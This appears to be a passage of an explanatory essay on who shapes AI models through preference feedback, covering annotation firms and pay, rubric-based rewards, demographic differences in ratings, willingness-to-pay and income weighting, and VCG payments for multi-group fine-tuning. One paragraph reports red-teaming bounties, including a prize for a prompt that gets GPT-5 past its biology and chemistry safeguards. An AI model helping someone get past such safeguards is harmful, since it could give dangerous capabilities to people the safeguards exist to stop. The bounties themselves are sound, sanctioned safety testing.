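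An annotator usually works under several layers of reviewers. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied these layers during several weeks of fieldwork at two image-labelling firms. One, in Buenos Aires, employed around 200 people, mainly from very poor neighbourhoods. At the other, in Sofia, about 98% of the workers were refugees from the Middle East. In Buenos Aires, an annotator with a question asked a reviewer, who could pass it to a team leader, then to a quality analyst and finally to the client, who made the final decision. When the researchers asked people at these and other firms to define quality, most said, in one form or another, that it means doing what the client expects.

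One client of the Sofia firm wanted annotators to label faces in photographs as male or female and to assign each to one of seven ethnic categories, such as "Caucasian", "Korean" or "Latino". The annotators found this easy, and the one who managed the project said that nobody had asked him about it. The firm's founder said of clients that when the firm was unsure, "we usually obey everything that they say".

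A large company gave several firms the same footage of a petrol station, asked them to count and classify the vehicles, and planned to hire whichever did best. It gave almost no other instructions, so a team in Buenos Aires could choose its own categories. The team's quality analyst said they tried to guess what the company would value most. The prospect of a contract influenced their judgment even where the company had given no instructions.

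Miceli and colleagues chose firms with clear hierarchies, and labelling vehicles is very different from judging a chatbot's answers. Their fieldwork shows how a client's view displaces an annotator's, but not how often the two would have differed. Many annotators thought the labels were self-evident, so they may have had no contrary opinion on much of the work.

If the annotator in the medical example does vote for the plain answer, whether that vote is used in training depends partly on the cost of labeling. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the vote would usually have stood, but any disagreement would have gone unrecorded because nobody else judged the same pair. If three people had judged it and the developer had kept only the majority label, two colleagues could have outvoted the annotator. An annotator who thought the answers equally good would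 have had no effect on the reward model, since OpenAI dropped ties before fitting it.

The annotator's own view therefore affects the result mainly in cases the guideline doesn't cover, and only if it passes screening and later checks. A developer that describes the result as simply what people prefer omits its own influence. Coyne calls a version of this "responsibility laundering", in which a developer presents annotators as independent judges while controlling their verdicts, and so appears to shift some of the blame for the model's behavior onto them.

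### The annotation market in 2026

Developers still buy most of this work through intermediaries. Scale AI and Surge AI built large workforces to write and grade chatbot answers. Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment platform, now specialises in professionals. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), Mercor reached a valuation of $10 billion in 2025 and says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been Mercor customers.

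Advertised pay varies widely between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job-listing site AITraining.jobs compiles from the platforms' public boards, covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance that was open to US residents, the median rate was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Across roles worldwide, the lowest median in the same category was $12, at Welo Data, partly because the platforms hire in different countries. For roles in English, platform medians ranged from $12 to $160.

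Some experts can earn even more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. By contrast, *Time* reported in 2023 that the outsourcing firm Sama had paid Kenyan workers about $1.32 to $2 an hour to label toxic text for OpenAI. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour under its contracts, which Sama said also had to cover costs such as managers and infrastructure.

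Advertised rates can overstate what people earn, because the work is irregular. 凤凰网 describes a former journalist and marketer, given the pseudonym Katya, who had lost work to AI. Through Mercor she joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and criteria for judging them. Her managers referred only to "the client" and did not say what the project was for. The project stopped after two days, and the managers cancelled it a few days later.

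In her next project, Katya judged whether the tone was suitable in conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. The client could have asked people in those countries what tone they wanted, but it paid her to decide.

In *Humans in the machine* (2026), the Turkish news site Bianet reports that people doing the better-paid annotation work include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and people with new advanced degrees who cannot find other jobs. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) calls the boom in such jobs both a bonanza and bleak. Even when the hourly rate is good, people in this position have reason to accept a guideline they dislike.

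Some annotators have begun to organise. The Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the campaign group TechEquity gathered American workers' complaints in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The workers complained of low pay, unpaid training, time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and sudden loss of access to work. An annotator who cannot find out why a reviewer marked an answer wrong can do little but guess what the reviewer wants.

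In September 2025, *Wired* reported that more than 200 contractors who evaluated Google's AI products had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some of them believed this was retaliation. Such campaigns have mostly concerned wages and job security, but workers could also bargain for control over guidelines.

### Expert-written rules and AI feedback

Katya's first project was part of a broader change in what developers buy. A model can learn to code by trial and error because a computer can test whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have responded by spending billions of dollars on professionals who write detailed criteria for good work.

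A language model can then check each new answer against the criteria, and the developer can use the total score as a reward in training. This gives the person who writes the criteria more influence than an annotator who compares answers. A comparison directly concerns only one pair of answers, whereas a lawyer who writes "must mention the filing deadline" may affect every later attempt at the task. The criterion can also preserve more detail of the lawyer's view, because it records what the lawyer thinks is important as well as which answer is better. But the client still chooses the task, has other people review the criteria and can discard them.

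AI feedback can remove the human annotator from individual comparisons. Coyne notes that it is much cheaper than human feedback, and that early studies found it about as effective or better on benchmarks. When a model applies a principle such as "avoid harm", it relies on what it learned about harm from its pre-training text. The people who wrote that text never agreed to act as annotators, and developers did not pay most of them for their writing.

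Zhang and Duan (2024), in *VickreyFeedback*, propose an auction to make preference data cheaper still. It adapts the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In their version, the sellers are four language models that answer the same prompt and declare the quality of their answers. The buyer keeps the best two answers and pays both sellers according to the declared quality of the second-best.

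The experiment simulated this with an existing set of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers that GPT-4 had scored. The standard method paired the best answer with a random one of the other three, while the auction method paired it with the second best. On a quarter of the data, a model trained on the auction's pairs did better against the original model than one trained on standard pairs. On the full data, the standard pairs did better until Zhang and Duan changed the training formula to give more weight to pairs with a large gap in quality. After that, the two methods were about equal.

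The auction got better value from a small budget by narrowing the data, with more answers from the strongest models and fewer bad ones to learn from. The simulation also assumed that sellers declare quality honestly, but under the stated payment rule, the second seller's own declaration determines its payment, so it would gain by exaggerating. No person judged any of the answers, so the only human view of what a good answer is came from whatever GPT-4 had learned.

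### What changes when different people supply the feedback

Who the annotators are matters only if their opinions affect their ratings despite all these controls. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, a study for the AAAI-26 conference. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five pairs of prompts and answers on gender-related subjects. Participants scored each answer on five-point scales for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness, producing 27,375 ratings. When several people rated the same answer, they disagreed about 85% of the time.

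Some of the disagreement was related to raters' gender, politics and race. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating, which can look larger than differences in average scores.

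Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models separately on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups, and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score the results. Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberal than with conservative feedback, and 0.046 higher with White than with Black participants' feedback. The paper's introduction describes these differences as roughly three to five percentage points.

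The choice of annotators therefore had a consistent but modest effect, and the method of handling disagreement had a larger one. Relative to no fine-tuning, keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, while reducing each item to a majority vote lowered it by only 0.158. This gap of 0.084 is more than twice the difference between women's and men's feedback. The extra data from keeping every rating probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because averaging the ratings leaves one figure per item, as majority voting does, and still lowered toxicity by 0.229. Majority voting seems to have discarded useful information about how strongly people objected.

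GPT-4o-mini's ratings agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but they also reflect its own standard of emotional awareness. A model trained on liberal feedback may have scored higher because liberal participants' standards were closer to that one. The score differences therefore support the claim that different groups' feedback produces different models more strongly than the claim that one group's feedback produces a better model. The study also did not vary pay, so it suggests only that a model's default behaviour may shift if the developer's budget leads it to hire one group instead of another.

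### Which tasks get attention at all

Spending also determines which subjects annotators work on. To build *GDPval* (2025), a test of how well models do professional work, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within them it chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, 44 in all, and asked experienced professionals to write tasks from their own work.

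Total pay is the number of workers multiplied by their average pay. An occupation with a million people earning $30,000 a year and one with 100,000 people earning $300,000 both total $30 billion. Each person in the second occupation therefore counts ten times as much towards selection, which is an almost pure case of money-weighted influence. Unpaid work, such as looking after a parent with dementia, isn't counted at all.

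*SWE-Lancer* (2025), by Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, scores models by how much money they would have earned on more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork, which had total payouts of $1 million. The jobs ranged from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. In the earnings total, that feature counts as much as 640 of the $50 fixes, even if those fixes would have helped far more people.

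There is a good case for choosing tasks this way, since developers cannot test everything and a price is some evidence that somebody wanted the work done. Tests of professional work also give little direct guidance on how a model should discuss politics or comfort a grieving user. They influence defaults indirectly, because developers try to improve the scores they track and may leave other behaviour to their more general training.

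*A benchmark map of the US economy*, by the labelling firm Mercor, examined 29 tests of AI on practical work and counted a task as covered if at least five test questions matched it. Only 208 of 923 American occupations had any covered task, and coverage rose with an occupation's total pay. The tests heavily covered lawyers' tasks that AI might help with, but barely covered those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work AI could affect to a similar degree.

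Mercor calls these figures provisional. It prioritized economically valuable tasks when it chose the tests, which could explain part of the pattern, and it has an interest in finding gaps because it sells data. Even so, the difference between lawyers and legal secretaries is hard to explain by how useful AI would be to each group.

### Bounties and sponsored feedback

A bounty rewards anyone who delivers a specified result, so it could in principle open this work to people whom no labelling firm would hire. OpenAI offered two in August 2025. One was a public contest with $500,000 in prizes for finding new faults in an open model, gpt-oss-20b. The other offered $25,000 for a single prompt that could get GPT-5 past its safeguards on ten biology and chemistry questions. OpenAI restricted the second to invitees and approved applicants.

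A bounty lets more people contribute to a goal, but whoever funds it still sets the goal. OpenAI defined what counted as a fault in both bounties, so someone who thought GPT-5 refused too many legitimate biology questions could not win by proving it.

A prize contest also favours people who can afford to work unpaid. Suppose a $25,000 prize takes 100 hours of work and an entrant has a 5% chance of winning. The expected reward is $12.50 an hour, but the entrant has a 95% chance of earning nothing. A well-paid engineer can treat this as a hobby, but Katya, who was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat, could not.

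Sponsored feedback lets an outside party choose the goal, if the developer agrees to use the data. The labour can be cheap. In the earlier example, a sponsor needed 401 comparisons to reverse a 70–30 majority among 1,000. At three minutes each, these would take about 20 hours and cost between about $240 and $6,000 at the advertised rates of $12 to $300 an hour. A commercial training set would need many more comparisons, but the main obstacle would probably still be getting the developer to accept them.

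Iceland is the closest well-documented example. In 2023, OpenAI reported that the language technology company Miðeind had assembled 40 volunteers to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, as part of a partnership with the Icelandic government. The volunteers chose the best of several answers and wrote better ones, and OpenAI used the results in further training.

Icelandic speakers gained from this, and other users lost little or nothing. Users would be worse off, however, if a drug company supplied comparisons favouring gentler descriptions of its products' side effects. Iceland could take part despite its small population because it has a government and a local company that could organise the work and get OpenAI's attention. A much larger group of speakers without either might get nothing.

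### Data as labour

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues proposed paying far more people for the data they contribute. They argued that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's use of free services that belongs to whoever collects it, and proposed treating it as labour instead. People would earn money for producing data, which would give them a reason to produce better data, and AI would create paid work as well as replace it. Because a few large platforms dominate the market and could keep pay low, the proposal also relied on competition, regulation and unions of data workers.

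One objection is that most people would receive very little. If a developer shared $1 billion a year equally among a billion users, each would get a dollar a year. A user's chats are useful to the developer mainly in combination with everyone else's, so one person who threatened to withhold theirs would have almost no bargaining power. A union could have more, since it could threaten to withhold a whole group's data.

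Payment could also make influence less equal. A market would pay most for the data developers most want, as it already does when one expert can earn $300 an hour and another $12. People with free time might produce a lot of data for the money, and they would gain influence wherever training counts comparisons instead of people.

Paying annotators more would not give them a say over whether the developer keeps their comparisons, how much weight it gives them or which model it trains on them. In the InstructGPT survey, 17 of the 19 annotators who replied agreed that OpenAI had paid them fairly, and none disagreed. Yet OpenAI had selected annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers, and it wrote the instructions they followed. Higher pay could also make annotators more cautious, because they would have more to lose if a reviewer marked them down.

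The best-paid experts seem to have more say, but probably because of their knowledge rather than their pay. A researcher who cannot tell whether a civil rights attorney's criterion is correct has to accept it or pay another attorney to check. The attorney's scarce knowledge raises both their fee and their authority. It gives no similar advantage on a question of values, such as how gently a model should describe the risks of an operation, because the researcher can simply disagree.

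To have more say over such questions, annotators would need rights over the process, such as the right to know what a project is for, to have the developer record their dissent instead of deleting it, or to help write the guideline. A union could bargain for these rights as well as for wages.

It is less clear whether giving annotators real authority would be fairer to everyone else. Forty contractors with authority over InstructGPT would have been a more varied group than OpenAI's researchers, but users had not chosen them either. Most of the annotators were young, and nearly all the instructions were in English. Coyne would grant such authority only to a random or representative selection of the population, which labelling companies have no reason to supply unless a client asks.

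## Does willingness to pay measure how much people care?

Counting annotators' verdicts, like counting votes, does not measure how much each person cares. Economists often try to measure this by asking how much each person would be willing to pay. Willingness to pay puts very different things on one scale, so a developer could compare a change in tone with a change in medical warnings. But it depends on a person's wealth as well as how much they care, and a developer who sees only the amount cannot separate the two.

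### What a price contains

Suppose a person has income y and gets v(y) units of well-being from it. Changing a default from A to B would give that person another Δu units. The most they would pay for the change, t, is the sum whose loss would exactly cancel the gain:

v(y) − v(y − t) = Δu

If t is small, each dollar given up costs about the same amount of well-being. Call that amount λ, the marginal value of money. The left side is then about λ × t, which gives

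t ≈ Δu / λ

In words, willingness to pay is roughly preference intensity divided by the marginal value of money.

λ usually falls as income rises. A simple and common assumption makes it inversely proportional to income, so that someone on $200,000 values a dollar a tenth as much as someone on $20,000. Say the poorer person values a dollar at 1 unit and both would gain 2 units from default B. The poorer one offers $2 and the richer one $20. A third person, on $20,000 but with 20 units to gain, also offers $20. The developer sees two identical offers from people who differ tenfold in how much they care.

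The formula becomes inaccurate when the stakes are large. Under the same assumption, it implies that someone on $20,000 with 30,000 units to gain would pay $30,000, which is more than they have. The exact answer is about $15,500, because each further dollar is harder to give up than the last. The formula is surely accurate enough for a small matter like whether a model explains its code, but it may not be for whether a model warns a patient about a dangerous drug interaction.

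Actual payments for AI are even less informative. A subscriber who pays $20 a month is willing to pay at least that much for the whole product, but the fee doesn't show how much they value one default over another. Payments from companies have a different problem, because a company has no well-being of its own. If a drug company offered $1 million for gentler descriptions of its drugs' side effects, the sum would reflect the sales it expected, not what the change was worth to patients.

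Even for one person, willingness to pay can be a misleading measure of what they care about. *Aggregation*, a chapter of the Stanford course on learning from human preferences, warns that behaviour can reflect habit or fatigue instead of what a person wants. Someone who eats Doritos whenever they are in the cupboard may still prefer a healthier diet. By the same reasoning, a user might pay extra for a flattering chatbot and wish they hadn't. The chapter also discusses "nosy" preferences, which concern what other people receive, such as not wanting anyone to see instructions for building a bomb. People may pay to satisfy these preferences too, so a wealthy group could outbid the people who would read the chatbot's answers.

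### One hundred users, twice

Suppose 100 people use a model. Ninety prefer default A by 1 unit each and value a dollar at 1 unit. The other ten prefer default B by 2 units each, but they are rich, so they value a dollar at only 0.1 units. Each of the ninety would pay $1 for A, and each of the ten would pay 2 / 0.1 = $20 for B.

Suppose instead that everyone values a dollar at 1 unit, and the ten prefer B by 12 units each, perhaps because they have a disability that makes A very hard to use. They would each pay $12.

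| Rule | The ten are rich and gain 2 units each | The ten are no richer and gain 12 units each |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | A wins, 90 to 10 | A wins, 90 to 10 |
| Total welfare | A wins, 90 to 20 | B wins, 120 to 90 |
| Willingness to pay | B wins, $200 to $90 | B wins, $120 to $90 |

A developer aiming for the greatest total welfare would choose wrongly by relying on willingness to pay when the ten are rich, or on the vote when the ten care most. It would need neither method if it could observe welfare directly, but it can only count votes or ask people what they would pay.

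If the rich ten each gain 2 units, they outbid the ninety once they value a dollar at less than about 0.22 units. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to income, this happens when they earn more than 4.5 times as much as the ninety, which is not unusual among users of a product sold worldwide. The vote gives the wrong result once the ten each gain more than 9 units. For most choices of tone or format, differences in feeling that large are probably rarer than differences in wealth, but they are easy to imagine for accessibility or medical advice.

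### Adding prices to preference data

Stated prices can improve training. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) starts from the problem that annotators who mark one answer as better don't indicate how much better it is. In the paper's example, one model corrects a critical medical error, a gain of 100 units, while another makes improvements worth 0.2 units each on two other prompts and so wins two of the three comparisons.

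A training method that uses only comparisons of responses to the same prompt provably cannot always find the best model. In the proof, two models differ on just two prompts, with Model 1 better on one and Model 2 better on the other. Two developers agree on both verdicts but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one prefers Model 1 overall and the other prefers Model 2. Because they agree on every comparison, they produce the same data, however much they collect. Any method must therefore give them both the same model, so one of them won't get the model they prefer.

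The Bradley–Terry rule infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose each answer. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the rule gives both improvements about the same score. Preference datasets also typically contain only one verdict on each pair, so this frequency can't be measured.

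They also showed that training trades prompts off against each other. They followed 100 examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average fit improved, but 27% of the examples had a worse fit at the end than at the start. The data gave no indication of whether these examples mattered least.

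To supply the missing information, Whitfill and Slocum hired five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with annotation experience. The annotators ranked pairs of answers and entered the most they would be happy to spend to get the better one. They made more than 25,000 judgments and reported that naming a price took about 6–10% longer than ranking alone. The prices look sensible. One annotator entered 6.34 for a question about data structures where the worse answer was only a spreadsheet error code. For a question about nuclear families where both answers were acceptable, the price was 0.13.

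Whitfill and Slocum then adapted DPO so that the gap it learns between two answers matches the stated price. In the most direct test, annotators priced the answers to three prompts on which two models differed, and separately chose the model they preferred overall. The price-based method favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the price-based method was right 92% of the time and DPO 33% (both could be right if the annotator was indifferent). Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this test and expanded the one that looked promising, so the true advantage may be somewhat smaller.

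In a simulation, an existing reward model supplied exact preference strengths in place of human judges. The price-based method achieved about 50% more reward than DPO, which indicates how much accurate information about preference strength can help. The simulation did not test whether people can provide that information.

The last experiment trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, on the real prices. The two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%), but the gap grew when Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by its price (56.7% and 52.8%). The price-based model did slightly better when the answers differed in substance and clearly worse when they differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). On the Arena-Hard benchmark, its answers beat GPT-4's 5.9% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the DPO model. Both rates are very low, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margin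 of error, so this last result adds little to the case.

### Whose dollars the experiment compared

None of the annotators paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum point to earlier research in which what people said they would pay did not differ greatly from what they actually paid, and exaggeration by a constant factor would do no harm here because only the relative size of the figures matters. But these annotators had nothing to gain from a particular result. Users who knew that a large figure could win them a default would have good reason to exaggerate, unless a payment rule made that costly.

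Whitfill and Slocum also divide each annotator's prices by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of that annotator's prices. This removes much of the effect of wealth. If a person's prices are Δu / λ, their spread is the spread of Δu divided by the same λ, so dividing by the spread cancels λ. A rich annotator who enters $20 and $2 gets the same two scores as a poor one who enters $2 and $0.20. Wealth can still affect which improvements a person values.

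Rescaling also removes real differences in how much people care. Suppose the ten users who gain 12 units from default B feel twelve times as strongly as the other ninety about every default. Rescaling shrinks their 12 units to 1, and A wins by 90 to 10, as in a vote. Rescaling gives each person about the same total influence and lets them concentrate it on what matters most to them, much as quadratic voting does with equal budgets of credits.

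This is less of a problem for Whitfill and Slocum's own purpose, because they model only the developer's preference and state that they are not combining different people's preferences. They assume that a dollar is always worth the same to the developer, so an improvement priced at $5 matters five times as much as one priced at $1. This does not follow when comparing a rich person with a poor one. Their annotators agreed only about 67% of the time on a small shared set, and the method has no rule for whose view should prevail when they disagree. The experiments are good evidence for asking people how much an answer matters to them, but not for giving richer people more influence.

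### Weighting dollars by income

Economists who compare costs and benefits across people have a possible remedy, which is to count a dollar for less when it belongs to someone rich. A standard formula for the weight is

w = (income / median income)^(−ε)

where ε measures how quickly the value of a dollar falls as income rises. If the formula is right, w equals the person's λ divided by the λ of someone on the median income. Multiplying willingness to pay by w then cancels the person's own λ and leaves preference intensity, on a scale that is the same for everyone.

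In the 100-user example, a weight of 0.1 reduces the rich users' $200 to $20, so A wins by 90 to 20. When all users are equally rich, every weight is 1 and B wins by 120 to 90. Correctly weighted prices therefore produce the better default in both cases, which neither votes nor raw prices do.

The US government briefly adopted such weights. In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on how federal agencies should analyse regulations, and recommended an ε of 1.4. If the median household income is $75,000, a dollar of benefit to a household on $25,000 would count as about $4.70. It would count as 25 cents for a household on $200,000 and about 3 cents for one on $1 million.

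Agencies did not have to use the weights. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) explains that agencies still had to publish the traditional estimate, which counts every dollar equally. They could treat the weighted estimate as their main one unless it was less informative about a rule's effects on welfare. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, welcomed the change as correcting "a clear empirical flaw" in much cost–benefit analysis, which ignores that an extra dollar is worth less to people with higher incomes.

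The revised circular applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, and to the remaining final rules only from January 2025. On 31 January 2025 President Trump's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) directed the budget office to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version, which the office did in February. In April, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) also withdrew a companion circular on federal programmes that had contained the same weights, and restored its 1992 predecessor. Trump's order was about reducing the cost of regulation and did not discuss the weights, so the repeal does not show that they were economically unsound.

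One serious economic objection is that the results depend heavily on ε, which nobody can measure precisely. A dollar counts 16 times as much for a household on $25,000 as for one on $400,000 if ε is 1.0, the inverse-proportion assumption used earlier, but about 49 times as much if ε is 1.4.

The formula also gives everyone with the same income the same weight. Suppose the ten users who gain 12 units each earn ten times the median, but have such large medical bills that a dollar is still worth 1 unit to them. The 2023 weights would reduce their combined $120 to less than $5, and A would win although B is better.

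Another objection is that weights can be a wasteful way to help poor people. If benefits to a household on $25,000 get a weight of 4.7, an agency could justify taking $4 from median-income households to provide something the poorer household values at $1. The poorer household would rather have $2 in cash, and the median-income households would keep the other $2.

US agencies already depart from willingness to pay when lives are at stake. Richer people will generally pay more to reduce their risk of death, but agencies put the same value on preventing a death whatever the victim's income. The revised circular told agencies not to add income weights to these values, on the grounds that a uniform value already adjusts for income. A developer could treat the most safety-critical defaults similarly, giving each person's safety the same value instead of asking what each person would pay for it.

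For other defaults, a developer would need to know what its users earn. Many users would refuse to say, and anyone who wanted more influence would gain by claiming to be poor. The developer could use each country's average income instead, but then a millionaire in Nairobi would get more weight than a cleaner in New York.

### Is a richer total a better one?

People who use income weights assume that unweighted willingness to pay needs correcting. Richard Posner, a legal scholar who later became a judge, took a different view. In the 1970s he proposed that courts should aim to maximise society's wealth. On his account, something valuable should go to whoever is willing and able to pay most for it.

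The philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked this idea in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980). In his best-known example, Derek is poor, sick and miserable. He owns a book that is one of his few comforts, but would sell it for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and content, and would pay $3 for the book on the off chance that he might read it. If an official takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, society is $1 wealthier by Posner's measure. Dworkin argued that society is not better off in any respect, and that wealth is therefore not valuable in itself.

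The willingness-to-pay formula explains the result. Say the book is worth 20 units of well-being to Derek, who values a dollar at 10 units, and 0.3 units to Amartya, who values a dollar at 0.1. Derek then values the book at $2 and Amartya at $3, so transferring it from Derek to Amartya raises wealth by $1 but lowers well-being by 19.7 units. The rich users who outbid the ninety are in Amartya's position.

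In *The Value of Wealth*, Posner (1980) replied that wealth maximisation was still "an ethically attractive guide to social policy", especially for law that judges develop case by case. But by the mid-1980s he was treating it as one consideration among several.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng offers a stronger reply in *Posner's Wealth Maximization for Welfare Maximization* (2016). He concedes that wealth is not an ultimate goal and that total wealth can depend on who owns what. In his example, one person owns everything in a society with 100 units each of two goods. If the owner values one unit of the first good as much as two of the second, everything together is worth 150 units of the first. If the owner instead values one unit of the second as much as two of the first, the same goods are worth 300 units of the first. Ng thinks this matters little in practice because most single decisions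 barely change relative prices.

Ng's main claim is that specific decisions should treat "a dollar as a dollar", while governments reduce inequality through general policies such as taxes and transfers. If courts and agencies favour the poor in every decision, people who earn more lose out, which discourages earning much as a higher tax would. It also misallocates resources. A tax that achieved the same redistribution would discourage earning too, but it would avoid the misallocation, so he concludes that every income group could be better off.

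Ng's argument depends on the redistribution happening. A court in a country with a working welfare state can reasonably hope for that, but an AI developer sets defaults for people in many countries that share no tax system. If wealthy Americans outbid poorer users in Kenya for a default, no government will compensate the Kenyans.

The developer could arrange the compensation itself. Suppose it chooses B, which the rich ten prefer, charges each of them $13.50 and gives each of the other ninety users $1.50. The ninety each lose 1 unit from the default but gain 1.5 from the money, and the ten each gain 2 units from the default but give up money worth 1.35, so everyone is better off than under A. If the developer chooses B only because the ten would pay, and collects nothing, the ninety each lose a unit and total welfare falls by 70. To set the right payments, the developer would have to know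 how much B was worth to each user, and the ninety would all have a reason to exaggerate their loss.

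## Can payments make people report their preferences honestly?

When one model is trained on everyone's reports, each person has a reason to exaggerate, because overstating a preference pulls the model further their way and they pay nothing for it. By the 1970s, economists had worked out how a charge can remove this incentive. Researchers have since adapted the method to language models, but its assumptions fit a handful of organisations sharing a model much better than they fit the public.

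### A charge equal to the harm done to others

Three groups have to share one default, either A or B. A is worth $60 more than B to group 1. B is worth $40 more than A to group 2 and $10 more to group 3. If all three report honestly, A wins by $60 to $50. But if group 2 claims $55, B wins by $65 to $60. Without a charge, group 2 gains $40 from this lie, and the groups together get $50 of value instead of $60.

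The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, named after the three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973, charges each group for the harm its participation does to the others. The developer works out which default would have won without the group, and how much better off the others would have been according to their own reports. When everyone is honest, B would have won without group 1, and groups 2 and 3 would have gained $50 between them, so group 1 pays $50 and comes out $10 ahead. A would still have won if either group 2 or group 3 had been absent, so neither pays anything.

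If group 2 claims $55 instead, A loses. Without group 2, A would have won by 60 to 10, so group 2's participation costs group 1 $60 and gains group 3 $10. Group 2 pays the difference, $50, for something worth $40 to it, and would have done better to tell the truth. Group 1 has no reason to lie either, because its charge depends only on what the others claim. When they claim their true values, it pays $50 whether it claims $60 or $600. If it claimed only $45, it would lose A and its $10 surplus.

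The charge does not compensate the losers. If the developer split group 1's $50 between groups 2 and 3 in proportion to their claims, group 2 could claim $49, raise group 1's charge to $59 and receive $49 instead of $40. To keep reports honest, the developer cannot let payouts depend on them in this way, so VCG alone cannot provide the compensation that poorer users would need when richer users outbid them.

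A developer that keeps the payments also earns nothing from a default that everyone likes and the most from one that splits its customers evenly. It may therefore prefer to have customers pay to compete over the default rather than offer a setting that lets each group choose what it wants.

### Training one model for several groups

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply the VCG payment to fine-tuning. They have in mind groups such as the departments of a company or the hospitals of a city, which share core values, differ in focus and split the cost of one model. Each group reports how many members it has, w_i, and a reward model that scores possible answers. The developer then looks for the model that maximises

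Σ w_i · v_i(model) − D(model, starting model)

Here v_i is the average score that group i's reward model gives to the model's answers, and D is a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Each group's weight is the number of people in it, and paying more does not raise it. The scores are also normalised so that none is negative and either the best answer scores exactly 1 or the scores of all possible answers add up to 1. A group can't gain influence by multiplying all its scores by ten. This is close to giving each person an equal voice, with money used only to keep the reports honest.

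Groups can still exaggerate when their scores are normalised. Theorem 4.2 in the paper shows that, without payments, a group that likes some answers more than others but scores every answer above zero can always do better by lying, whatever the other groups report. It only has to lower the score of the answer it likes least. A group that likes all answers equally has no reason to lie. A further theorem gives a condition under which groups that already score some answer at zero also gain by lying, and Sun and colleagues argue that this condition will nearly always hold.

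A small invented example shows how much misreporting can change the result. Two groups have five members each, and the starting model gives answers A and B equally often. Group 1 slightly prefers A, scoring it 1 and B 0.8. Group 2 strongly prefers B, scoring it 1 and A 0.2. Weighted by group size, the totals are 6 for A and 9 for B. With the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty at a strength of 3, the trained model's odds of giving B are exp((9 − 6)/3), or about 2.7 to 1. If group 1 instead reports a score of 0 for B, B's total falls to 5 and A becomes the more common answer.

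| | Group 1 is honest | Group 1 scores B at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model gives A | 27% | 58% |
| True value to group 1 | 4.27 | 4.58 |
| True value to group 2 | 3.92 | 2.67 |
| Group 1's charge | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Value to group 1 after the charge | 4.24 | 3.59 |

To find the charge, the developer adds up the other groups' weighted scores and subtracts the drift penalty, first for a model trained without group 1 and then for the model trained on everyone. Group 1 pays the difference. An honest group 1 pays almost nothing because it barely changes the model. The lie gains group 1 only 0.31 but raises its charge by 0.96.

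Sun and colleagues prove that under this charge each group does best by reporting its preferences and size truthfully, whatever the others do. The charge is never negative and never exceeds what the model is worth to an honest group. For common penalties, including the one in this example, any other charge that keeps groups honest differs from this one only by an amount the group's own report cannot affect. However, the proof needs an objective that adds up the groups' scores, so a developer that wanted to do as well as possible for the worst-off group could not use the same charge.

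The main practical drawback is that the developer has to train an additional model for each group, to find out what training would have produced without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can compare checkpoints saved during the main run, which needs no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop each extra run early, which keeps the guarantee but can leave the developer owing money to a group.

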